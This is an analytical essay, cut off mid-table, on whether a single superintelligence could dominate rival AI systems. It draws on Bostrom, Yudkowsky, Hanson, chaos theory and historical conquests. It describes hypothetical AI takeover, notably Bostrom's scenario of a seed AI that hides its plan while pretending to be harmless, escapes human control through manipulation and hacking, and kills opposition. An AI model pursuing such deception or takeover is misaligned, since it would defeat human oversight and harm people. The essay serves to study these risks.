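# Could One Superintelligence Dominate a World of Rival AI Systems?

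## What it would mean for one AI system to dominate

Companies and states are competing to build more capable AI systems, and several strong systems already exist. If one became far more capable than its rivals, it might settle the future for all of them, or the rivals might keep enough strength to hold it in check. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have debated this question in roughly its present form since 2008. Most of the vocabulary they now use comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Some of the disagreement comes from people using the same word for different things, so this section defines the terms first.

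### The basic terms

A *superintelligence*, as Bostrom defines it, is an intellect that far outperforms humans at nearly every kind of mental task that matters to anyone. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but they don't qualify because their ability is too narrow. In *Superintelligent*, an entry in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out a finer scale that runs from subhuman to optimal, meaning that no better performance is possible. On that scale, a superintelligence must, in every cognitive domain, either beat all humans by a significant margin or already perform optimally. Both definitions compare the machine only with people, so ten superintelligences could exist at once, and one might be far more capable than the others or only a week ahead of them.

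A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder take lasting control of the world against all opposition. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) paraphrases Bostrom's definition as technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. How large the lead must be depends on the strength of the opposition. According to *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might fall well short today.

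Having the advantage also differs from using it. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed over this distinction in a 2008 blog exchange, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky called a technology "winner-take-all" if it tends to give some local group or machine the *option* of ruling the world, whatever that group or machine then does with it. Hanson worried that rivals who expect somebody to get this option may start to treat the contest as a total war before anyone has it. He argued that a total war exists as soon as any substantial group believes it does.

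If the holder uses the advantage and the result lasts, the outcome is a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, though he called the question open.

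In a *unipolar* outcome, one dominant AI system, or whoever directs it, shapes the future. In a *multipolar* outcome, several AI systems or their owners keep enough power to check one another. Definitions vary slightly. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who call estimating the odds of each outcome "the polarity problem", assume in both cases that superintelligences already shape the future more or less alone. *Multipolar Scenarios*, by Raemon and Dakara, counts as multipolar any future in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, including one that people still run. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), is stricter. It requires that no system be able to destroy or control the others, and that this situation last for a significant time.

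Domination by one AI system is only one way to form a singleton. Yudkowsky sketched a fallback in case no mind can improve itself fast enough to take over. It would be a sort of constitutional operating system for the world, with its top-level controls set by majority vote. Many separate minds would exist under it and none would rule, but the arrangement as a whole would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

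### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that the most capable system "would win" may mean any of four things:

1. The system predicts better than its rivals. It foresees events, or the effects of its own actions, more accurately than they can.
2. It wins most of its contests with them.
3. It gains a decisive strategic advantage.
4. It keeps that advantage.

Each of these can be true while the next one down is false.

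Predicting better than a rival does not guarantee winning. Yudkowsky points out that a superintelligence could not force a win at tic-tac-toe against a human, even though it would play optimally. It would see to the end of every line of play, but a careful ten-year-old can nearly do the same, so the game ends in a draw. Better prediction wins a contest only where the rival has missed something and the better predictor can act on it. World politics is far more complex than tic-tac-toe, and a large part of the dispute is about how much extra foresight would help there.

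Winning most contests also does not guarantee a decisive advantage. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) uses the great powers of 1910 as an example. Any of them could beat weaker regions of the world, but resistance from the other great powers kept each from taking the rest. Kokotajlo also argued that a power about thirty years further ahead could have taken over the world, though he later wrote that his original argument had made a big mistake. Even without that argument, the example shows that a country can win nearly all its wars against weak opponents and still face a few opponents it cannot beat combined.

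The American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 is the usual example of an advantage that its holder failed to keep. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts serious discussion at the time of two ways to exploit it. The United States could build up its arsenal and threaten the Soviet Union with a first strike, or it could use the monopoly to bring about a world government with itself at the centre. It did neither, and it lost the opportunity when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The monopoly may never have been decisive, however. Wu thinks the gap between the two countries was too small, and if so, the episode shows that a lead can be big without being decisive.

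To keep a decisive advantage, the leader must continually stop others from catching up. Bostrom thought that a singleton might manage this permanently if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge. His claim is about what those technologies could do, so evidence that an AI system reasons or forecasts well has little bearing on it.

The four claims also do not strictly build on one another. For example, a state with ten times as much computing hardware as anyone else might gain a decisive advantage even if its system predicts no better than its rivals' systems.

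### Capability, power and control

A distinction between capability and power underlies the four claims. Capability is what a system can do, and power is what it can change in the world. A system that can design a new weapon has that capability even without a factory, a network connection or anyone willing to build the weapon, but if it has none of these, it has very little power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow for this distinction when they model conflict between AI systems. They treat a system as "released" only once it pursues its goals autonomously, and they expect both attack and defence to take longer if the first such systems start without internet access.

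Bostrom's best-known argument for a close link between capability and power is a comparison with gorillas. Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, so, Bostrom writes, the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. The comparison is hard to dismiss as evidence that a very wide gap in capability can turn into power, but it is weaker evidence about a contest between AI systems. The gorillas had no allies nearly as clever as humans, whereas the rivals of a leading AI system might well have strong systems of their own.

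Some people have also been far ahead of their field without gaining much power over how it developed. Hanson's example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, each generation helping to make the next. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubts that even travelling forward in time to see modern tools demonstrated would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

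His case also shows the difference between prediction and control. A *predictive advantage* is the ability to foresee events, or the effects of one's own actions, more accurately than rivals can. *Control* means acting, and correcting those actions as needed, to bring about a chosen result. (Many AI researchers also use "control" to mean human oversight of AI systems, but that is not the sense used here.) Either ability can exist without the other. Astronomers can predict eclipses very precisely but cannot move them, and a simple thermostat can keep a room at twenty degrees without predicting anything.

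### What counts as one system

"One AI system" could mean a single model (one set of trained parameters), all the running copies of that model, or the company or state that directs the copies. Whether one system could dominate its rivals depends on which meaning is used.

If a firm sold the same model to every government on Earth, a single system would dominate by a count of models. The balance of power might still look much as it did before, because the governments would turn their copies against one another. As Grace points out in her notes on Bostrom, the copies of an AI could together far outdo the rest of humanity's joint efforts without the AI having a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties might control different copies, which would then not act as a unit. She adds that technologies usually end up spread among many owners in this way.

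So it makes more sense to count AI systems by who or what directs them. Any number of copies, of one model or several, count as one system if they act towards the same goals under the same direction. If a company or state directs them, the dominant party is the company or state together with its machines. If nobody does, it is the AI itself. This fits Bostrom's idea of a "collective superintelligence". *Superintelligence 5*, an earlier part of the same reading guide, describes this as a set of smaller, interacting intellects that becomes stronger when it gains members or organises them better.

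On this way of counting, it also matters who controls the AI. Grace distinguishes the group that works on an AI project from the group that controls it, and notes that a company that builds an AI may not make the decisions for the versions it sells. A small board could gain power from an AI that thousands of engineers built, or a government could take over the project.

The other question is whether the dominant party would stay united. Human organisations leak secrets and work against themselves as they grow, partly because selfish behaviour is easier to hide in a large group. Wu argues that an AI would avoid this because its parts share the interests of the whole and so have no motive to betray it, but this assumes that their interests would stay the same. Copies that start out identical may spend months on different tasks, with different information and instructions, and nobody can settle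 by definition whether they would still work toward the same goals. If they would, one project could grow enormous without the usual leaks and infighting, but otherwise a seemingly unipolar world could break up from the inside.

### Where the debate came from

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) quotes Alan Turing, who expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. The statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen in 1959 and named the process an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines. Good was concerned with the gap between machines and people, while Hanson and Yudkowsky later debated whether one machine could pull far ahead of everybody else. Yudkowsky expected a fast, local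 jump, in which a single AI would improve itself within weeks or even hours until it was far smarter than anything else around. Hanson found the speed the hardest part to believe, and he saw that the rest depended on it, since the jump would have to be over before rival teams could catch up or react. In a live debate in 2011, they argued over whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the future world than the first movers in farming and industry had. In his book, Bostrom then framed the question as how far ahead the leading project would be of the next. According to Grace's summary, he found that leading projects in some past technology races had been ahead by a few months to a few years, and he argued that a faster rise to superintelligence would make a lead of that length a greater advantage.

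This argument has produced three views. The first is that a system far more capable than its rivals would use its lead in thinking to gain a lead in everything else, and so would win. The second is that the world is too unpredictable for any mind to plan far ahead, so beyond some point extra intelligence helps little. The third is that weaker rivals can copy the leader, join forces against it and threaten it with enough damage to keep it from ruling them.

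## The view that the most capable system would win

Bostrom set out the longest version of the first view in *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of a research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, gave a blunter one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As the title suggests, they think that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever made it. Bostrom is more cautious. He thinks a single system would probably dominate if the rise to superintelligence is fast, and he is less sure if it is slow. The two books still share most of their reasoning about who would win:

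1. There is a lot of room above human ability.
2. Cognitive ability converts into technology, money, persuasion and strategy.
3. A dominant agent has reason to stop its rivals from catching up.
4. So the first system to gain enough ability will act before its rivals do, and it will win.

The conclusion also depends on timing, since the leader must have long enough to act before the next system arrives.

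Bostrom's reasons for the first premise are partly physical. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while computer chips run through billions of cycles a second. A brain also has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can be much larger. He also argues from evolution that humans started a technological civilisation about as soon as they were clever enough, so they are more likely to be near the bottom than the top of the range of minds that could have done so.

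The third premise is that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep rivals weak, because a rival of similar strength could one day take away whatever the agent wants. The American government held back from weakening its rivals in the late 1940s, and Bostrom lists reasons why a human organisation might hold back: people care less about each further gain in wealth or territory, they dislike huge gambles, and leaders can't fully rely on their subordinates. An AI might have none of these reasons, but the premise is weaker for an AI that takes orders, because the company or state directing it would still have them.

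### How thinking could turn into power

To explain the second premise, Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a later part of Grace's reading guide, summarises them. The superpowers differ a good deal in how far ahead their user must see, though Bostrom did not sort them this way.

| Superpower | What the AI could use it for | Need for long-range prediction |
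|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | Low, because it can test each change and keep the ones that work |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | High, because opponents respond over months or years |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control | Low in a single conversation, high for shifting public opinion over years |
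| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure | Low, because the flaw already exists and an attack on it soon works or fails |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | Low, because experiments show whether a design works |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on a takeover | Low for ordinary paid work, high for speculation |

To design a better drone, an AI needs good ideas and a way to test them, and it needs much the same to break into a rival's data centre. It can do both without knowing who will govern France in five years. So even if nobody can forecast world politics, a system could still pull ahead in technology research and hacking, and it might then win with better weapons or stolen computers instead of a better long-term plan. It would still need some foresight to decide which weapon to build, or to judge whether a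 break-in would start a war.

However, Bostrom counts an AI's ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the *combined* abilities of the rest of the world in that area, including those of rival AI systems. An AI could be the best hacker on Earth by a wide margin and still not qualify if its rivals and human experts could together do more. The list therefore describes an AI that already surpasses all its opponents combined, which is a large part of what the argument is supposed to establish.

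An AI would not need to start with all six superpowers. If it were good enough at AI research, it could build the social or strategic skills it lacked. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers first build a "seed AI", which acquires the missing superpowers through the kind of intelligence explosion Good described. It then secretly makes a robust long-term plan while pretending to be harmless. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. The secret stage depends most on foresight. Rival AI systems would also make the most difference at this stage, because the opponents in the scenario are human and might miss signs of deception that another advanced AI would notice.

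Bostrom defines a threshold of ability above which a patient, united agent with no rivals could eventually take over much of the accessible universe, and he thinks present human intelligence is already above it. If he is right, division and carelessness are mostly what keep humanity from such a future. A leading AI also wouldn't need extraordinary abilities to expand very far once its rivals were gone, so most of the difficulty would be in removing them.

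*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to the small increase in brain size that separates humans from other apes and the enormous increase in power that followed. Davis replied that much larger increases in brain size earlier in evolution had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse.

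One reader of the guide pointed out that the growth in human power over the last 20,000 years came almost entirely from writing, farming and accumulated knowledge, rather than from any change in human intelligence. Another answered that people in the Old Stone Age had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that intelligence mattered mainly because it let people build up knowledge and pass it on. Modern AI systems start with most of what humans have written down. This helps the leading system against people, but gives it little advantage over rival systems, which start with nearly the same knowledge.

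Turning ability into money has a further weakness, because money is worth something only while other people honour it. When the same readers discussed an AI that won a large share of the world's wealth by trading, one predicted that governments would close the stock markets rather than put up with it. A new weapon or a stolen password works without anyone's consent, which is another reason technology research and hacking matter so much to the argument.

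### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky has long used an everyday example to argue that people can be confident a superintelligence would win even if they can't foresee what it would do. A visitor to an unfamiliar city gets a lift to the airport from a friend who lives there. The visitor can't predict which way the car will turn at any junction, but can be almost certain that it will reach the airport, because the visitor knows where the friend wants to go and that the friend knows the way.

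A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves, since anyone who could do that reliably would play as well as the grandmaster, but can still expect to lose. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a similar distinction between easy and hard predictions in general. It is easy to predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water, but hard to predict where each of its molecules will go. They think the outcome of a conflict with a superintelligence is also easy to predict, and that critics who ask for the exact steps of the takeover are asking for the hard prediction.

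This reasoning is a sound answer to people who dismiss the danger because nobody can describe the takeover in detail. But it works only if we already know that one player is stronger at this particular contest and that skill decides the contest, as it does in chess but not in a lottery. Chess players learn who is stronger from the records of millions of games, whereas nobody has a record of superintelligences competing for control of the world. Any confidence has to come from how AI systems perform at parts of that contest, such as research and hacking, and from a judgement about how much the rest depends on luck and resources.

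### The room above human ability

Ten years ago, the claim that ability could go far beyond the human level rested mostly on analogies and on comparisons between brains and chips. AI systems have since provided much more direct evidence, especially in mathematics.

One of the three results in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October 2026, is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus extremely sharply only for very short times, so at a typical moment they are focused much less sharply than at their peak. According to 杨's (2026) Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, three mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. In 2025, two mathematicians proved the three-dimensional case of the Kakeya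 conjecture, which follows from local smoothing. OpenAI's model proved local smoothing in every dimension, which also settled Kakeya in every dimension. The key step was constructing a new auxiliary equation. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and, a day later, a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step.

Some of the best specialists in the field had tried for decades to solve the problem before a machine did, so it had not been neglected. The same announcement included a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logical puzzles. Most experts had believed it, and hundreds of papers had relied on it. OpenAI had also announced in September, as Quanta Magazine reported, that 10,000 AI agents had resolved a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow.

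The advantage is broad as well as deep. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined an earlier OpenAI release, from 6 October, with results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that the company had given its model. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and 42% of them had a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and fourteen others had needed repairs. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. The release had no results for more than nine in ten of the problems, so there seems to be plenty of room for a later system to get well ahead of this model too.

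Cryptography bears more directly on power, because a state that could break its rivals' codes could read their plans. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly helped with project management. The attack exploits a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure HAWK relies on. For the smallest version of the scheme, it reduces the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.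 The larger versions are still impractical to attack.

The cryptographer Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, pointed out that the attack involves no fundamentally new mathematics and extends well-known tools that any specialist could have picked up. On his reading, the model beat what people had done, but this doesn't show that it did something they couldn't do. The local smoothing proof is better evidence of a gap in ability. The difference may not matter much in a contest, though, because a defender who lacked the time or patience to find a flaw is as exposed as one who lacked the ability.

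How much a system can improve on human work also varies from one target to another. In late November, Anthropic published an attack by unreleased Claude models on two encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the attack only slightly weakened the mathematics behind the standards, and that the company saw no real-world risk to today's security. A much more capable system may gain little where people have already done most of what is possible.

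### From proofs to strategy

All of these successes came in fields where somebody can check the answer. A computer can verify a Lean proof, and the attack on HAWK either recovers a key or doesn't. A system can therefore make thousands of attempts and keep whatever works, and its developers can train it on the successes. A system can't test a plan to outmanoeuvre a rival state this way, because the plan may run only once, the outcome may take years to appear, and the opponent will adapt.

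Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, raised this worry the day after the 6 October release. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, he wrote that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or might owe its success to Lean and artificial training data in a field where answers can be checked. The later proof of local smoothing makes the mathematical ability even more impressive, but it doesn't settle which explanation is right, because answers can be checked there too.

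Anthropic's other main result from July, which bears more directly on the question, is that Mythos Preview also improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, by a factor of 200 to 800. The model's first attempts ended with messages that AES was too well studied for anything easy to remain. The researcher prompted it to look for genuinely new ideas, and later had to steer it away from simple attacks and from switching to a different cipher. The model did the mathematics almost entirely by itself, but a person chose the target and insisted that it was worth pursuing, and those decisions are closer to strategy than the mathematics was. The result was also harder to check than the one on HAWK, because nobody could run the attack from start to finish. The model found the method in a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident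 that it was correct.

So the evidence for the first premise is now very strong in mathematics and good in cryptography. It supports the second premise for technology research and hacking, where tests are often quick, but gives much less support for strategizing. This evidence also compares AI with people, while the conclusion is about the leading AI and its rivals. Anthropic's list of recent research-level mathematics includes results from Google and OpenAI models as well as its own, so at least three companies now have models that exceed human ability in some mathematical research.

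### Small forces that conquered large societies

Kokotajlo used the great powers of 1910 to show how rivals can hold one another back, but he has also argued that a fairly small advantage can sometimes be enough to win. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he responded to people who assume that anyone who wants to take over the world must first have more power than the rest of the world combined. He called this model of conflict simplistic and gave counterexamples from the early sixteenth century.

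Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might take over without first outgrowing the whole world, much as three commanders succeeded against opponents whose combined strength was far greater than theirs. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec Empire had fallen. Francisco Pizarro had fewer than 200 men when he captured the Inca emperor in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually commanded about a thousand European soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, a tiny country with a weaker economy than the region he was attacking. By Kokotajlo's account, Albuquerque had carried out most of his plan by 1513. Kokotajlo attributes the three men's success to better technology, strategy and diplomacy.

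The most common reply is that disease explains the conquests. Smallpox killed a huge number of people in the Americas, and it probably helped to start the civil war that had divided the Incas before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo answers with Afonso, who had no such help because the peoples around the Indian Ocean already lived with the same diseases as Europeans. This is a good answer to the claim that disease explains everything, but Afonso's conquests were much more limited. He took ports and sea routes while the great land powers of Asia stayed independent, so of these cases, his looks least like a complete takeover.

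Critics also point out that the Spanish didn't conquer Mexico alone. By Kokotajlo's own figure, local allies made up about 98% of Cortés's army. One could say that the Aztecs' enemies overthrew them with some Spanish help. Kokotajlo sees the alliances as part of the method, by which a small force with an edge persuaded large groups to fight one another and ended up ruling them all. Both descriptions fit the facts, and the second should worry anyone who expects a leading AI's rivals to unite against it. But it also means the conquest depended on divisions that already existed.

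It is hard to know how much was due to his skill, partly because the Spanish wrote much of the history. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish accounts presented the conquest as a just war and portrayed the local people as childlike. Writers with those aims had good reason to exaggerate how easily clever Spaniards outwitted the local people. Kokotajlo later read more of the history and said his overall opinion hadn't changed.

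He also chose cases in which the small force won. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, with much the same weapons as Cortés, and only four of them survived. The three conquests show that a much smaller side can take over, but not how often such attempts succeed.

Whether a leading AI could dominate its rivals depends partly on how close they are to it in capability. The Aztecs and the Incas had never met people with steel, horses and guns, and they had little time to acquire them or to learn how Europeans fought. Spain used the same weapons against France in a series of wars between 1494 and 1559 but could not conquer it, because the French had them too. A leading AI whose rivals are only a few months behind may be in a position more like Spain's against France than Cortés's in Mexico.

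## The view that unpredictability limits any mind

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that more intelligence keeps bringing more power. People who hold the second view accept that a machine could think far better than any human, but argue that no mind, however capable, can predict a complicated world very far ahead. If so, the leading AI's predictive advantage would shrink the further ahead it planned.

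In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant. He wrote that it would see the future as clearly as the past. A machine that came close to this could plan around every move its rivals might make. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that no measurement is ever exact, and that in some systems a tiny initial error soon ruins the forecast.

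### How quickly a forecast fails

Mathematicians call such systems *chaotic*. The gap between the true state of a chaotic system and a forecaster's estimate grows exponentially, so an error of size δ at the start becomes roughly δe^(λt) after a time t. Here λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow in that system. Eventually the error reaches Δ, the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful. Solving for the time at which this happens gives the prediction horizon T:

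T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

A better instrument or a cleverer forecaster can make δ smaller, but the horizon grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks. Each halving of the starting error adds the same amount of time, about 0.69/λ. If a forecaster starts with an error one thousandth of the size she can tolerate, she needs to reduce it to a millionth of that size to see twice as far ahead, and to a trillionth to double the horizon again.

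Heninger analyzed a simplified game of pinball for the research group AI Impacts. Three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps L of 5 cm between them. A ball bounces among them without friction, and the player tries to keep it there for as long as possible. Suppose the ball arrives a tiny distance d to one side of where the player aimed. Because the disk is curved, the ball hits it at an angle that is off by at least d/R, and the bounce doubles that error. When the ball reaches the next disk, it is at least 2L × d/R off course. Since 2L/R is 5, every bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

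If the player places the ball to within 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, the error grows 5¹² (about 244 million) times over 12 bounces, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the middle of a disk could miss it. The player can't do much better, because quantum mechanics implies that fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces.

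In the formula, λ for this game is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. A player who can place the ball to within 0.1 mm can predict about three bounces before the error reaches the radius of a disk. Atomic precision is a million times finer but adds only ln(10⁶)/ln 5, or about 8.6, bounces. Still, a player who can foresee nearly twelve bounces will easily beat one who can foresee three, so there can be a clear winner even when no player can predict far ahead.

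The horizon varies enormously between systems because λ does. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), errors in chaotic networks of neurons typically grow almost threefold in less than a second. In the slow churning of rock beneath the Earth's crust, the same growth probably takes at least 100,000 years, too long to affect anyone's plans. Nobody has a comparable figure for world politics, and AI Impacts grants that it is hard to prove that things like markets are chaotic in the strict sense. The formula explains why a limit could exist, but without that figure it can't be used to work out whether the limit for politics is a week or ten years.

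### What the weather shows

Meteorologists have studied the limit on prediction for longer than anyone else. Heninger and Johnson wrote in 2023 that after about 10 days, a detailed simulation of the atmosphere does worse than a guess from historical records for the same place. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, an essay that accepts these limits but denies that they would stop a takeover, puts the limit at two weeks. The formula may even overestimate how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Small swirls of air change much faster than whole storm systems, so a very small error grows faster at first than a larger one, and each further improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before.

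Machine learning has since made forecasts somewhat more accurate and greatly reduced the computing they require. In December 2024 Google DeepMind published GenCast, a model trained on decades of weather data. It produces a 15-day forecast in minutes and beat the leading European system on 97% of the measures the company compared. Most of the gain in accuracy came within the old limit, where forecasts could still improve.

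In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), Vonich and Hakim got useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead by adjusting the starting conditions fed into an earlier DeepMind model. However, they found the right adjustments by using the weather that actually followed, which no real forecaster has. Selz and Craig had found in 2023 that a similar model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so models of this kind may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. The two-week figure may be too low, but nobody can yet use this result to make useful forecasts further ahead.

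Averages can often be predicted even when particular events can't. A forecaster in March can't tell whether it will rain in Paris on 20 July, but does know that July will be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might be better than people at finding such regularities. They add that in some chaotic systems the averages also drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started, and then much of this kind of prediction fails too.

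Chaos rules out some stories about superintelligence. AI Impacts describes one in which an AI locked in a box says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with factories building weapons for the AI. Such a plan works only if every link turns out as the AI foresaw, and a chaotic system somewhere along the chain will break it. But AI Impacts also says that few people base their case on such a story. Bostrom's takeover scenario relies on a robust plan, one that still works when many details turn out differently.

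### Rivals as a source of unpredictability

A rival that guesses the leader's plan will change its own plan, whereas forecasting a storm does not change its path. In markets, for example, traders who notice a pattern in prices act on it, which usually destroys the pattern.

Researchers have studied this effect in games where the players learn from experience. In a 2002 study by Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, two players of rock-paper-scissors gradually shifted towards whichever moves had been more successful. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) recounts their finding that this kind of learning can become chaotic even in a very small game. Each player keeps adapting to the other's last adaptation, and a tiny difference in how they start can lead to completely different play later.

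Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, then asked how common this is. They gave two simulated players 50 possible moves each and drew the payoffs at random. Each player kept a running score, Q, for every move, and updated it after each round:

Q(new) = (1 − α) × Q(old) + the move's average payoff against the opponent's current strategy

The number α sets how quickly a player forgets. At α = 0 the player remembers every round, and at α = 1 it considers only the latest. The player then chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where a larger β means a stronger preference for moves that have worked so far. This rule describes fairly well how people learn in laboratory games.

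The outcome depended mainly on how long the players' memories were and how far their interests conflicted. When one player's gain was nearly always the other's loss and both forgot quickly, their strategies usually settled down. With long memories and unrelated payoffs, play often became chaotic, and the chaos could have so many dimensions that it was practically indistinguishable from random noise. The players' winnings also changed in bursts separated by quiet periods, much as prices do in financial markets.

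In simpler kinds of chaos, a careful observer can predict what comes next from similar moments in the past. When the chaos has many dimensions, no realistic amount of data contains enough similar moments. Galla and Farmer therefore conjectured that some games are impossible to learn by any method that works from past play. This limit would apply to a superintelligence too.

*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* extended the model beyond two players, and its simulations and calculations pointed to complex, unsettled play almost everywhere once the number of players was large. A world with many AI systems and many governments might therefore be harder to forecast than one with two superpowers. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found that chaos can appear even with two players who have only two moves each. It also discusses economic models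 in which perfectly informed players do no better than less sophisticated ones, because of the cost of guessing an opponent's moves and the interaction between competing forecasts.

This last result is the most relevant to whether the cleverest system would win, and it suggests that being the cleverest would bring no advantage in some contests. But most of this research has a weakness as evidence about a superintelligence. Galla and Farmer's two players follow the same simple rule, and neither tries to work out how the other thinks. A far more capable player might discover its opponent's rule and predict the next few moves quite well, even if it could not predict the distant future. A fight to the death between two systems is also close to pure conflict, where play is more likely to settle down.

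A weaker rival can also make itself unpredictable on purpose. If a player in rock-paper-scissors chooses every move by rolling a die, no opponent can do better than break even on average. Armies vary their patrol routes at random for the same reason. Random choice protects a rival only when it has several options that are about equally good, and it doesn't help if every option loses.

### Long plans and short tasks

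The computer scientists Barak and Edelman use unpredictability to argue, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), that no single AI would come to dominate. They accept for the sake of argument that somebody could build an AI with long-term goals of its own and abilities far beyond any human's, but they doubt that it would beat people who also had AI systems.

They first divide work by how soon somebody can judge it. A program, a bridge design or a scientific paper serves what they call a *short-term* goal, because other people can test it on its own merits. A strategy for a company or a country serves a *long-term* goal, because nobody can be sure it was good until it has played out, perhaps years later.

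Their main claim is that extra intelligence helps less as the forecasting horizon gets longer. For events in the near future, a sophisticated forecast can be much more accurate than a rule of thumb. Further out, everyone's errors grow until the best forecast is no better than a simple baseline that a moderately skilled person could use. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises people to focus on questions of middling difficulty, because effort makes little difference on very easy or hopeless ones.

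A hostile superintelligence would face humans aided by AI systems that do engineering, hacking and analysis in pursuit of short-term goals. If such systems provide most of AI's useful power, both sides will have that power. The superintelligence would then have to win by making better long-term plans, the task where its intelligence helps least.

Barak and Edelman illustrate this with two companies. One has a human chief executive with an AI adviser, which must explain how each decision would improve something people can measure. It might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The other has an AI chief executive that follows a strategy too complicated to explain. They compare this to a chess program that sacrifices its queen when the only justification is an enormous tree of possible moves and replies. The board would have to trust the AI blindly, perhaps for years. Barak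 and Edelman expect such elaborate strategies to fail in so unpredictable a world, and they think a sensible board would refuse to take the risk.

Their evidence about people comes from Dal Bó and colleagues, who compared the results of cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army with the men's later careers.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
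|---|---|---|---|
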